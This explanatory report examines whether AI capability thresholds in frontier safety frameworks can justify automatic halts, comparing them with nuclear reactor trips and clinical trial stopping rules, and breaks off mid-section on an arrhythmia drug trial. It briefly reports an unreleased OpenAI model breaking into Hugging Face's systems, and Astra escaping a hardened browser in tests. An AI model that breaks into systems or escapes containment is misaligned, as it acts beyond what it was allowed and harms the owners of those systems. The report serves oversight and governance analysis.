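# Missing validated harm models behind AI capability thresholds

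## How an automatic halt is supposed to work, and what a harm model adds

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model at which the developer has said it will add safeguards, hold the model back or stop work on it. The ability might be guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, or breaking into well-defended computer systems without a person directing each step. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI published the first policies setting such thresholds in late 2023. Others followed, many of them after a summit in Seoul in May 2024 at which sixteen companies promised to say what level of risk they would find intolerable. These policies are often called frontier safety frameworks, "frontier" meaning the most capable models of the day.

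People who want AI capability thresholds to be binding often point to older fields, where an instrument reading can shut down a nuclear reactor or a count of deaths can stop a clinical trial. In both cases someone chose the trigger beforehand, and tested evidence connects the measurement to the harm. Such evidence is mostly missing for AI. People disagree about whether imprecise measures of capability can still support an automatic halt, or whether someone must judge each case as it arises.

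### The parts of a halt

Any automatic halt has four parts: a measured quantity, a threshold, an action that follows when the quantity crosses the threshold, and a rule for resuming. In a household circuit breaker, the quantity is electric current, the threshold depends on the breaker's rating, and the action is to cut the circuit. To resume, someone flips the switch back, and the breaker trips again if the fault is still there. No one has to decide whether to cut the circuit when the current crosses the threshold, because an engineer made that decision years earlier. A prespecified automatic halt is a stop of this type, with a trigger written down beforehand and no new decision needed before it takes effect.

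The rule for resuming matters because a halt without one lasts either forever or until somebody decides to end it. In the second case, people still exercise discretion, but over when to restart rather than when to stop.

The engineer could choose a sensible rating because the path from current to fire is well known. Current heats the wire, with heating rising roughly as the square of the current. A hot wire damages its insulation, and damaged insulation can start a fire. A harm model is an explicit account like this one, which traces the steps from a measured quantity to a harm and estimates how likely each step is. It counts as validated once people have tested it against observed outcomes, and expert agreement that it sounds plausible is not enough.

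### Reproducible readings and valid readings

A measure is reproducible if two testers get the same reading from the same thing, and valid if the reading tracks the harm. Discussions of AI thresholds often confuse these two properties, but the distinction is important.

Suppose a householder replaced the breaker with a device that cut the power whenever the month's electricity use passed 500 kilowatt-hours. Any two people reading the meter would agree on the number, and the device would work without supervision for years. But it would offer almost no protection against fire, since a house can use a lot of electricity safely and burn down while using very little. The householder also couldn't use fire risk to explain why the limit was 500 rather than 300 or 900. An automatic rule can run on a measurement that is only reproducible, but justifying its threshold requires the measurement to be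 valid too.

Judgements can also have some validity without being consistent. Panels of specialists might judge the danger of AI models quite well on average, even if any two panels disagreed about a particular model. Their judgements could not trigger a halt automatically, because someone would first have to decide which panel to believe.

Critics of the frontier safety frameworks have raised both problems. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, a Tech Policy Press essay on Anthropic's policy, distinguishes turning an idea such as "catastrophic risk" into indicators from getting different observers to read those indicators consistently. The best-known official standard addresses only the second problem. In 2023, the UK government recommended that developers define their thresholds through observations specific enough that "multiple observers with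 access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes this test in its review of criticisms of existing frameworks. One of its examples shows how a threshold can fail the test: an early OpenAI threshold depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and reasonable observers could disagree about what "meaningfully" required.

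More precise wording would fix that defect but would not improve validity. Two observers could agree that a model had answered 80% of a set of virology questions correctly and still not know from that score whether the model made an attack more likely.

### What the safety frameworks do with capability

Under the frameworks' "if-then" structure, a developer whose model can do some dangerous thing must put certain protections in place before going on. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two thresholds. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that, without extra safeguards, could make extreme harm possible. Once a model has crossed it, an "acceptable training or deployment threshold" determines whether the safeguards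 are good enough for training or release to continue. Crossing the first threshold therefore triggers protective work, and the developer halts only if the safeguards fall short of the second.

These frameworks use capability as a proxy for risk. Pistillo writes that they presume certain levels of capability pose unacceptable risk unless protective measures are in place. METR, a research organisation that helped originate such policies, compares twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and finds capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Firstpost reported in February 2026 that Anthropic, one of the eight, had removed the clause requiring it to pause or delay training when a model's abilities exceeded the company's safety controls. Lawmakers have also borrowed the structure. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose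 AI asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. In the passages METR quotes, both texts leave the actual levels to the developers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains one of the clearest written rules for a halt. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human intervention. OpenAI is then supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The threshold, the action and the rule for resuming are set in advance, but the measured quantity is less clear, and the halt isn't automatic. OpenAI runs automated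 tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability level. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results, and the finding reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations.

According to the same document, OpenAI tracks a category of risk closely only if it can find tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm", where severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The validity of such a test depends on two links, one from the test score to an ability in the world and another from that ability to deaths or damage. OpenAI checks its automated tests with "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies and expert attempts to misuse the model.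 These checks address the first link by giving evidence of whether a model has crossed the capability threshold. Even if a model passed every check, the likelihood of an attack would still be unknown.

OpenAI first applied the Critical cybersecurity level in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model then in development, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 28 August, it restarted a large training run that it had been holding back. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, based on benchmark results and expert-led tests in which Astra broke out of a hardened web browser. OpenAI released the model with strengthened protections on 3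 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The threshold clearly had consequences, but it is hard to say how much of the delay it caused, because another unreleased OpenAI model had meanwhile broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the training pauses were partly a response to that. In any case, people at OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the level, which work should stop, and when the new controls were good enough. By then the company was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

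### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A developer could set a limit on harm directly instead of using capability as a stand-in. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the standard account of the difference. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, while a capability threshold describes only what a model can do. For AI, a risk threshold might state that the chance of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Other industries have long used such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

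Koessler and colleagues place training compute, capability and risk on a chain of proxies for harm, which are quantities people measure because they are easier or earlier to observe than the harm itself. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is very easy to measure but a very imperfect guide to risk. Capability is a better guide and somewhat harder to measure. Risk is what matters, but estimates of it are the least reliable. Much of it depends on factors outside the model, including how many malicious people there are, how competent and willing they are, and how well society has prepared.

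They propose deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds in three steps. The first is to decide how much risk is acceptable. The second is to build a risk model, which maps the pathways from a model's abilities and other risk factors to harm. The third is to use the risk model to find the level of capability at which risk would exceed the limit, and set the capability threshold there.

In an invented example, ten groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, each with a 1% chance of success, and the risk threshold allows AI to add no more than 0.1 successful attacks a year. If *N* is the number of attempts, *p* the chance of success without the AI model and *q* the chance with it, the added harm is *N* × (*q* − *p*). With ten attempts, *q* can rise to 2% before reaching the limit, so the capability threshold should be set at the level of help that raises a group's chance of success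 to 2%. With only two attempts a year, *q* could rise to 6%. An AI model that raised the chance of success to 4% would therefore exceed the limit with ten attempts a year but not with two, even though its test scores would be the same in both cases.

For this sum, a harm model has to supply estimates of the number of attempts and the unaided chance of success, as well as the test score that corresponds to a *q* of 2%. A list of plausible pathways contains none of these figures. Yet Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and much less how likely that was. They add that leaving out likelihood can make thresholds too strict, since other obstacles may stop the harm. The limit itself can't come from a harm model, because choosing it involves weighing lives against benefits. *Evaluating AI Providers'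 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer it assessed below 25% on defining how much risk the developer would tolerate, and found that many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) concedes that capability is an indirect proxy for risk, but defends it as a workable compromise because it is more closely connected to risk than training compute is and easier to measure than risk itself. Aviation regulators can set limits on risk because they have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail. AI has little history to draw on, may fail in unprecedented ways, and has effects that depend on how people and institutions respond. This is a good reason to prefer capability as the measure, but it does not help anyone decide where to set the threshold.

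Koessler and colleagues recommend much the same division of labour. Companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds for their decisions and use risk thresholds to help set them. But setting them this way requires risk estimates, and capability thresholds were attractive because those estimates are unreliable. The paper acknowledges this and advises that, until the estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform where capability thresholds are set but not determine it, alongside expert judgement and principles of safe design. It adds that capability thresholds, too, may only inform a decision to proceed or stop. For an automatic halt, a capability threshold has to determine that decision.

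### The argument against automatic AI halts

The case against letting capability scores stop AI development by themselves has three premises:

1. In older fields, automatic halts rest on validated links between the measured quantity and the harm.
2. AI capability scores have no such link to the harms at issue.
3. AI capability scores also err low, so a model may become dangerous before its score reaches the threshold.

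Therefore, the argument concludes, no one can justify an automatic halt that runs on AI capability scores.

People who otherwise disagree about AI support parts of this argument. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from MIRI, a research institute long critical of the leading developers, contrasts AI practice with nuclear power, where running a plant legally requires a deep understanding of the underlying mechanisms. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, described safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence about risk, as something to build towards, and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. In support of the third premise, OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

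The argument needs a fourth premise, that an automatic halt is justified only if a validated harm model supports its trigger. The first three premises describe what older fields have and what AI lacks, which isn't enough to draw a conclusion about whether a halt is justified. Someone could accept those three and reject the fourth, perhaps because a badly placed threshold might still be better than none.

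The sections on nuclear reactors and clinical trials concern premise 1, and the trials also show what can go wrong with surrogate endpoints, the measurements that researchers use in place of outcomes such as death. The evidence on premise 2 comes from biological weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and limits on pretraining loss and training compute. Premise 3 depends on the elicitation gap, the difference between what a test brings out of a model and what a determined user could bring out. The relevant cases for premise 4 are the halts that stock exchanges and AI companies have made without any harm model.

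## Nuclear reactors: from fuel damage to a shutdown setting

A reactor's protection system automatically shuts the reactor down, or "trips" it, when an instrument reading reaches a value called the setpoint. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common kind, control rods then fall into the core, absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. Engineers determine the setpoint by starting from the harm, an escape of radioactive material, and working back to an instrument reading. The steps between the two make up a harm model, and some are much better supported by evidence than others.

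### From a radioactive release to a safety limit

Almost all the radioactive material in a reactor is in its fuel, ceramic uranium pellets stacked inside thin metal tubes. The tube wall, or cladding, is the first barrier between that material and the public. The second is the steel vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the third is the containment building. American regulators set limits that protect these barriers, because an alarm that responded to radiation outside the plant would come too late.

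The central rule is 10 CFR 50.36 (*Technical specifications*, as worded in July 2026 in eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations). It defines a safety limit as a limit on an important physical variable, such as pressure, that is necessary to protect one of the barriers. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operating company must shut it down and get permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before restarting it. Automatic devices must be set to correct the problem before the reactor reaches the safety limit.

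The limits come from each plant's safety analysis, a set of calculations about how the plant would behave in an accident. In an NRC example, if the analysis assumes that coolant pressure never exceeds 1,325 pounds per square inch, that pressure becomes the limit in the plant's licence.

### Boiling as a stand-in for fuel damage

The limit that protects cladding during everyday disturbances is less direct because it concerns how water boils. Water flowing past hot cladding can form small bubbles that break off and carry heat away. If the cladding gives off heat too fast, the bubbles merge into a film of steam, a change engineers call departure from nucleate boiling. Steam removes heat poorly, so the cladding's temperature jumps. According to NRC's *Thermal and Hydraulic Design* (2007), a manual for staff who review reactor designs, this eventually leads to fuel failure and the release of radioactive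 material into the coolant.

Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues explain in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models* how this change became a proxy for fuel damage. Engineers can predict the power at which it will happen, and the NRC has long accepted a margin below that power as one way to show that fuel will stay intact. The proxy is cautious because cladding weakens or melts only if its temperature rises far enough after the change.

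The predictions come from experiments in which engineers pump water through electrically heated copies of fuel bundles and raise the power until the surface temperature jumps. They fit an equation to the results, then divide the heat flow at which the equation predicts the change by the heat flow in the reactor. A ratio of 1 means that the change should be starting. Because the equation has errors, the reactor's ratio must stay somewhat above 1. An NRC document on one such equation, from the fuel supplier Exxon, describes 14 test series with 714 data points, covering different heated lengths, rod diameters and power patterns. Exxon proposed a minimum ratio of 1.17, which corresponded to a 95% probability of avoiding the change.

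This figure has to meet the 95/95 criterion, which requires at least a 95% probability, at a 95% confidence level, that the hottest fuel rod will not undergo departure from nucleate boiling in normal operation or in disturbances expected during the plant's life. The confidence level is needed because the probability for the rod is estimated from a limited number of tests.

For example, suppose engineers run 59 independent tests and record the equation's error in each. The chance that none of the 59 errors falls among the worst 5% of possible errors is 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 4.9%. The engineers can therefore be just over 95% confident that the largest error they saw is at least as large as 95% of all possible errors. With only 20 tests, their confidence would be 64%.

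The criterion leaves some chance that a rod will fail. The NRC manual also accepts an alternative limit under which 99.9% of the rods avoid the change in boiling, so 50 rods in a core of 50,000 might undergo it. Under the manual, reviewers also check that each equation is used only within the range of its tests. Hundreds of test results validate this part of the harm model within that range, but they cover only the change in boiling, and everything beyond it needs separate evidence.

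### Working out one setpoint

A high-power trip shuts the reactor down when its power climbs too high. The values in this example are illustrative. With temperature, pressure and flow held fixed, the hottest fuel rod would reach its boiling limit at 120% of full power. In the accident under study, power rises by 2 percentage points a second, and the control rods take effect one second after the trip signal. Power will therefore rise another 2 points after the signal, so the signal has to come by the time power reaches 118%. Engineers call this value the analytical limit, the point at which the accident calculations assume that protection begins.

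The instrument may not read 118% when the true power is 118%. Suppose it has a known tendency to read 1 point low, along with four independent random errors:

- 4 points, because detectors outside the core see an uneven pattern of power inside it
- 2 points from the calibration of the detectors against measured heat output
- 2 points from drift between calibrations
- 1 point from the test equipment

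Independent errors rarely all reach their worst values in the same direction at once, so adding them up would exaggerate the total. It is their squares that add, and the combined error is the square root of the sum:

√(4² + 2² + 2² + 1²) = √25 = 5 points

The 1-point tendency to read low is not random, so the engineers subtract it in full.

| Step | Illustrative value (% of full power) |
|---|---|
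| Hottest rod reaches its boiling limit | 120 |
| Rise in power before the control rods take effect | −2 |
| Analytical limit | 118 |
| Known tendency to read low | −1 |
| Combined random error | −5 |
| Highest acceptable setpoint | 112 |

This follows the approach in the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (Regulatory Guide 1.105, 2021). The guide endorses an industry standard, the International Society of Automation's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018), which requires the allowance for each random error to meet the 95/95 test.

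If the engineers had simply added the four random errors, the total would have been 9 points instead of 5, and the setpoint would have been 108%. The NRC guide describes a long-running discussion about which method to use for an instrument that drifts by up to 0.25% of its range every six months and goes 24 months between calibrations. Adding the four periods gives a drift of 1%, while taking the root of the sum of squares gives 0.5%. The smaller figure is right only if the instrument drifts at random. Errors that always run in one direction do not partly cancel in this way, and they are also a concern with AI test scores.

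Under the guide, engineers who have too little data for a statistical estimate of the error must choose an outer bound for it, document their reasons, and treat the bound as if it met the 95/95 test. They can therefore still set an automatic trip with poor data, but usually with a wider margin and a lower setpoint.

A margin can be too wide to be workable. The reactor in the example normally runs at 100%, 12 points below the trip setpoint. If the combined random error were 20 points instead of 5, the setpoint would fall to 97%, and the reactor would trip before reaching full power. An imprecise measurement can support an automatic halt only if someone can credibly bound its error and the gap between normal operation and danger is wide enough to accommodate that error.

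Plants relied on automatic trips long before this arithmetic was standard, so regulators evidently made shutdowns automatic without waiting for a full account of instrument error. According to the guide, many older plants set the acceptable range for their instruments without a consistent, formal analysis of error. Another NRC document attributes the problem to varying methods and confused definitions, which may have let plants run outside their licence conditions. Industry and the NRC began work on a common standard in the mid-1970s, and it came out in 1982. The 2018 revision was the first to require 95/95 for individual errors.

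### The experiments behind the cladding limits

After a trip stops the chain reaction, radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at around 6% of full power just after shutdown, and can melt the core if the cooling water drains away. Reactors therefore have emergency systems that inject water after a leak, and those systems must meet the limits in 10 CFR 50.46. eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, also current in July 2026, covers breaks up to the complete severing of the largest coolant pipe. The calculated cladding temperature must not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C), and oxidation must not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point.

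These figures are limits for a calculation, which has to show that the emergency cooling would start soon enough and deliver enough water to stay within them. They are not setpoints, so no instrument trips the reactor at 2,200 °F. The rule requires companies to compare their calculations with experimental data and to allow for the uncertainty.

Both limits guard against brittle cladding. Hot cladding absorbs oxygen from steam, and badly oxidised cladding can shatter when cold water floods back over it. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, announced the limits in 1973. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the commission wanted the pellets to stay in their separate rods, where water could reach them, rather than fall into a heap that would be hard to cool. Much of the evidence came from Oak Ridge National Laboratory,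 where D. O. Hobson heated pieces of cladding in steam, cooled them suddenly, and squeezed rings of the metal to see whether they bent or broke.

Later experiments have weakened the case for those exact numbers. From 1997, the NRC supported tests at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, the Kurchatov Institute in Russia and the Halden reactor in Norway. The tests used cladding from fuel that had spent much longer in a reactor than fuel did in the early 1970s. Such cladding has absorbed hydrogen from the cooling water, which speeds up embrittlement. The tests showed that cladding could meet both limits and still turn brittle. A 2006 test at Halden on very heavily used fuel also showed an effect that nobody knew about when the commission wrote the rule. More than 40% of the fuel crumbled almost to powder, and a large amount escaped through a split in the cladding.

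More tests on pieces of cladding also can't establish whether meeting the temperature and oxidation limits would keep the core coolable. *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis evolution* (2026) describes those limits as surrogates for a core that water can still cool. But the NRC concedes that, without a credible analysis of the forces on a damaged core, there is no absolute measure of how much ductility the cladding needs. It is also unclear what would happen to cooling if some rods snapped in two. The agency relies on a sensible engineering judgement, preferring to keep some ductility because brittle cladding might shatter under a small load.

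Regulators have been slow to act on the new findings. In 2008, NRC researchers recommended revising the limits. In 2016, the staff sent a draft rule to the commissioners, who returned it for more work in April 2024. The July 2026 proposal would leave 2,200 °F in the existing rule and create a voluntary alternative, 50.46a, with the figure only in guidance. Companies that chose the alternative would have to account for the newly discovered forms of embrittlement. The proposal had evidently not taken effect by 28 October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different measure was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same presidential order. Meanwhile, the NRC checks each year that plants still have adequate protection.

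A validated limit can remain in use after the conditions it was validated for have changed. The 1974 limits were well founded for the fuel used at the time, and fuel changed over decades, which gave researchers time to notice.

### From fuel damage to deaths

None of these numbers came from an estimate of how many people an accident would kill. The rule on safety limits dates from 1968 and the cladding limits took effect in 1974, but the first full estimate of public risk, the Reactor Safety Study, did not appear until October 1975. Before that, regulators relied on conservative bounds. They assumed a very bad accident, such as a complete break in the largest pipe, made pessimistic assumptions about the cooling, and required the plant to be able to withstand the accident.

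Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study for the NRC. His team drew diagrams called event trees, which start from a fault such as a broken pipe and branch wherever a safety system could work or fail. Multiplying the frequency of the fault by the probabilities along a path through the tree gives the frequency of that accident. The team then used models of weather, population and radiation dose to estimate how many deaths each release of radioactive material would cause. The team put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and expected most such accidents to kill few people or none. Researchers have since tried a comparable calculation for AI-assisted cyberattacks.

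The study's harm model was complete but had little validation, because no large commercial reactor had yet melted down. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the general method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its support for the executive summary in January 1979.

The risk of death from a given radiation dose is still uncertain. In its 2026 proposal, the NRC uses an estimate of four fatal cancers for every 10,000 people who each receive a dose of 1 rem. At that rate, the dose would raise a person's chance of dying from cancer from 20% to 20.04%. The agency adds that the true risk could be higher, or zero at low doses, and that an increase this small would probably be impossible to detect.

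Newer American rules connect operating limits to releases. Part 53, an alternative licensing route, requires the limits that a plant needs to meet its safety criteria for an accident (eCFR). For the reactors now running, though, the tested part of the chain ends at or near fuel damage. Premise 1 of the argument against automatic AI halts is therefore true of reactors only if "harm" includes damage to the fuel. Holding AI to the nuclear standard would mean requiring a tested link between a capability score and some event just short of the harm, rather than a reliable forecast of deaths.

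### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, two months after the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. Most of what follows comes from the commission's report, published that October.

Shortly after four in the morning, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and about eight seconds into the accident the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. The valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

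At about two minutes, falling pressure automatically started the emergency pumps, which injected roughly 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the coolant. No instrument showed the water level in the core. In normal operation the pressurizer level is a fair proxy, because a high level means the rest of the system is full. But the open valve was at the top of the pressurizer, so water surged up towards the leak while steam formed elsewhere in the system. The gauge therefore showed a high and rising level while the reactor was losing coolant.

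The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, the operators shut one down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The core later boiled partly dry. Kemeny's commission concluded that the accident would have remained a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

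The gauge gave a reproducible reading that was no longer valid. It measured the level in the pressurizer correctly, but because of the leak, that level no longer indicated how much water was in the core. The automatic system responded correctly to pressure, which was still a good sign of trouble, but people then overrode it because of the pressurizer level, a worse proxy. This supports automatic protection, at least where designers have chosen the measurement well. The accident also shows the limits of a halt, because stopping the chain reaction did not make the fuel safe, and the plant still depended on what people did over the next few hours.

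In September 1977, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut the emergency injection while the pressurizer level was rising. That reactor was running at only 9% of full power and suffered no damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, urged the company to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so before the Three Mile Island accident.

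The accident also provided a rare check on the Reactor Safety Study. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks contributed more to the risk of a melted core than large pipe breaks. The commission concluded from the study's figures that an accident like this one should have been expected within the roughly 400 reactor-years that American plants had accumulated by then. The fuel was severely damaged, but the later steps towards harm did not follow because the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material. The commission expected either no additional cancer deaths or too few to detect.

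After the accident, the NRC required better ways to tell whether the core had enough cooling. Its review manual calls for an "unambiguous indication" of inadequate cooling and lists suitable instruments, including meters that show how close the coolant is to boiling, systems that measure the water inside the reactor vessel, and temperature sensors where the coolant leaves the core.

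## Clinical trials: stopping for deaths and trusting stand-in measurements

In a randomised clinical trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a new treatment or to an alternative, often an inactive placebo. The groups then differ only by luck and by treatment, so a large enough gap in outcomes is evidence that the treatment caused it. Many trials run for years, so statisticians examine the results at intervals to learn before the planned end whether the treatment is killing people or saving them. These checks are called interim analyses, and a rule written beforehand sets how extreme the results must be to justify stopping the trial.

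Clinical trial stopping rules are the second common model for AI halts, after the reactor trip, but they are a weaker model than people often suppose. A committee usually decides whether to act on them, and a trial that counts deaths needs no harm model because it measures the harm directly.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Suppose a trial has two groups of equal size and the drug does nothing. Each death is then equally likely to fall in either group. Statisticians can roughly judge the gap between the groups by calculating *z*, the difference in deaths divided by the square root of total deaths. If 60 patients die in one group and 40 in the other, *z* is 20 ÷ 10, or 2. When the drug does nothing, *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time, so researchers conventionally treat values outside that range as evidence of a real effect.

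That 5% applies to a single look. If the researchers check after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 deaths, and stop the first time *z* passes 1.96, a useless drug has five chances to look helpful or harmful. The chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%, nearly three times the intended rate. It would be about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) if the looks were independent, but each one includes all the earlier deaths.

In 1979, the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that corrects for this by being very strict at first and relaxing as the data build up. One way to apply it is to calculate a separate *z* for each batch of 20 deaths and keep a running total. The researchers stop if the total reaches 4.56 in either direction. If the drug does nothing, there is a 5% chance of this happening at one or more of the five looks. Dividing the running total by the square root of the number of batches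 gives the ordinary *z* for all the deaths so far, so the critical value at look *k* is 4.56 ÷ √*k*.

| Look | Share of planned deaths | *z* needed to stop | Chance of a gap this large at that look alone, if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

At the first look, even a split of 20 deaths to none would not be enough, since its *z* is only 4.47. At the last look, a split of 61 to 39 would be enough. The final threshold is barely above 1.96, so the four earlier looks make the final test only slightly harder to pass.

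Requiring stronger evidence to stop a trial in its early stages also helps guard against overestimating the treatment's effect. A trial that stops when its results are at a high point tends to exaggerate that effect, and the medical statistician Stuart Pocock observed that the major benefits that seemed to justify stopping early often look smaller in later reports.

### What a data monitoring committee does

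The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drug trials in the United States. Its *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), still labelled a draft in July 2026, strongly recommends a data monitoring committee for any trial in which patients risk death or serious illness. Most committees consist of doctors and at least one statistician, and FDA guidance from 2006 allows as few as three members. Only the members and the statisticians who prepare their reports should see the results for each group while the trial is running. Researchers who knew which group was doing better might change whom they enrolled or how they treated patients.

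When a result crosses a boundary, the committee discusses it in a closed session. Its members can ask for further analyses and weigh the result against side effects, other outcomes and evidence from related trials. They then recommend continuing, changing, suspending or ending the trial, but the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) makes the final decision.

Boundaries for benefit constrain the sponsor most, because researchers who claim success early without crossing one lose control of the false-positive rate. A trial that crosses one may still continue. Rules for futility, when a trial has little chance of showing a benefit, are looser. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft of an international guideline, generally recommends making them nonbinding, because the decision to stop is "usually not an algorithmic process" and may depend on information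 outside the main result. Some statisticians have proposed binding futility rules, which make it easier to declare success later, but a sponsor who ignores such a rule invalidates the calculation that justified the easier standard. Under the 2024 guidance, stopping for harm usually requires weaker proof than stopping for benefit, and the committee should also consider how much good the treatment might do.

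A committee can consider more than statistics when deciding whether to stop a trial. In the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which compared the drug propranolol with placebo in 3,837 people, the committee recommended stopping nine months early because propranolol was clearly working. *Data and Safety Monitoring in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial* (Friedman, DeMets and Hardy) reports that the committee considered several statistical methods and also what the consent form had told participants.

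A trial boundary sets a measured quantity and a threshold in advance, but someone usually still has to decide whether to stop the trial when the threshold is crossed. Like a trial's monitoring committee, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. However, the group is internal, whereas the FDA guidance treats a committee's independence from the sponsor as critical and warns against members with a significant financial stake.

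Committees have still acted when they had discretion. DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, in *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention*, present nine trials with evidence that a treatment did harm, eight of which ended early. They chose these cases for teaching, so the proportion doesn't measure how often committees miss a harm.

### When a trial measures something else

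A trial that counts deaths can need thousands of patients and several years. Researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, because it changes sooner or in more patients. For example, blood pressure can stand in for strokes, and tumour size for survival. A trial that relies on a surrogate needs a harm model, because someone has to show that improving the measurement improves the outcome.

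In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a demanding definition. A surrogate is valid for a treatment if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Statisticians usually express his criteria as four conditions:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome.
3. The surrogate is associated with the true outcome.
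4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the true outcome does not depend on which treatment they received.

The fourth condition is P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*), where *T* is the true outcome, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment. This means the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome.

Correlation satisfies only the third condition. Suppose that 8% of heart patients with frequent irregular beats die within a year, compared with 2% of patients without them. This correlation is consistent with three different outcomes for a drug that abolishes the beats. If the beats cause the extra deaths, the drug should bring the death rate down to 2%. If scarred heart muscle causes both the beats and the deaths, the drug will leave the rate at 8%. And if the drug also sets off a fatal rhythm in some patients, more than 8% will die, even though the surrogate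 improved in every patient.

The second and fourth conditions require data on the true outcome in people who did and did not receive the treatment, so researchers have to count the harm itself at least once to validate a surrogate. Even then, the fourth condition is hard to establish, because failing to find a leftover effect does not prove that there is none. A surrogate that works for one drug may fail for another that acts on the body differently.

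### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many survivors of a heart attack have premature beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. By the 1980s, doctors knew that frequent premature beats were associated with roughly four times the risk of death. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed these beats very well. Many people therefore believed that the drugs should save lives, according to DeMets and Friedman's *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, although earlier trials of such drugs had not shown fewer sudden deaths. The FDA had approved encainide and flecainide for serious rhythm disorders, and by April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other, according to manufacturers' estimates in Maloney's *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989).

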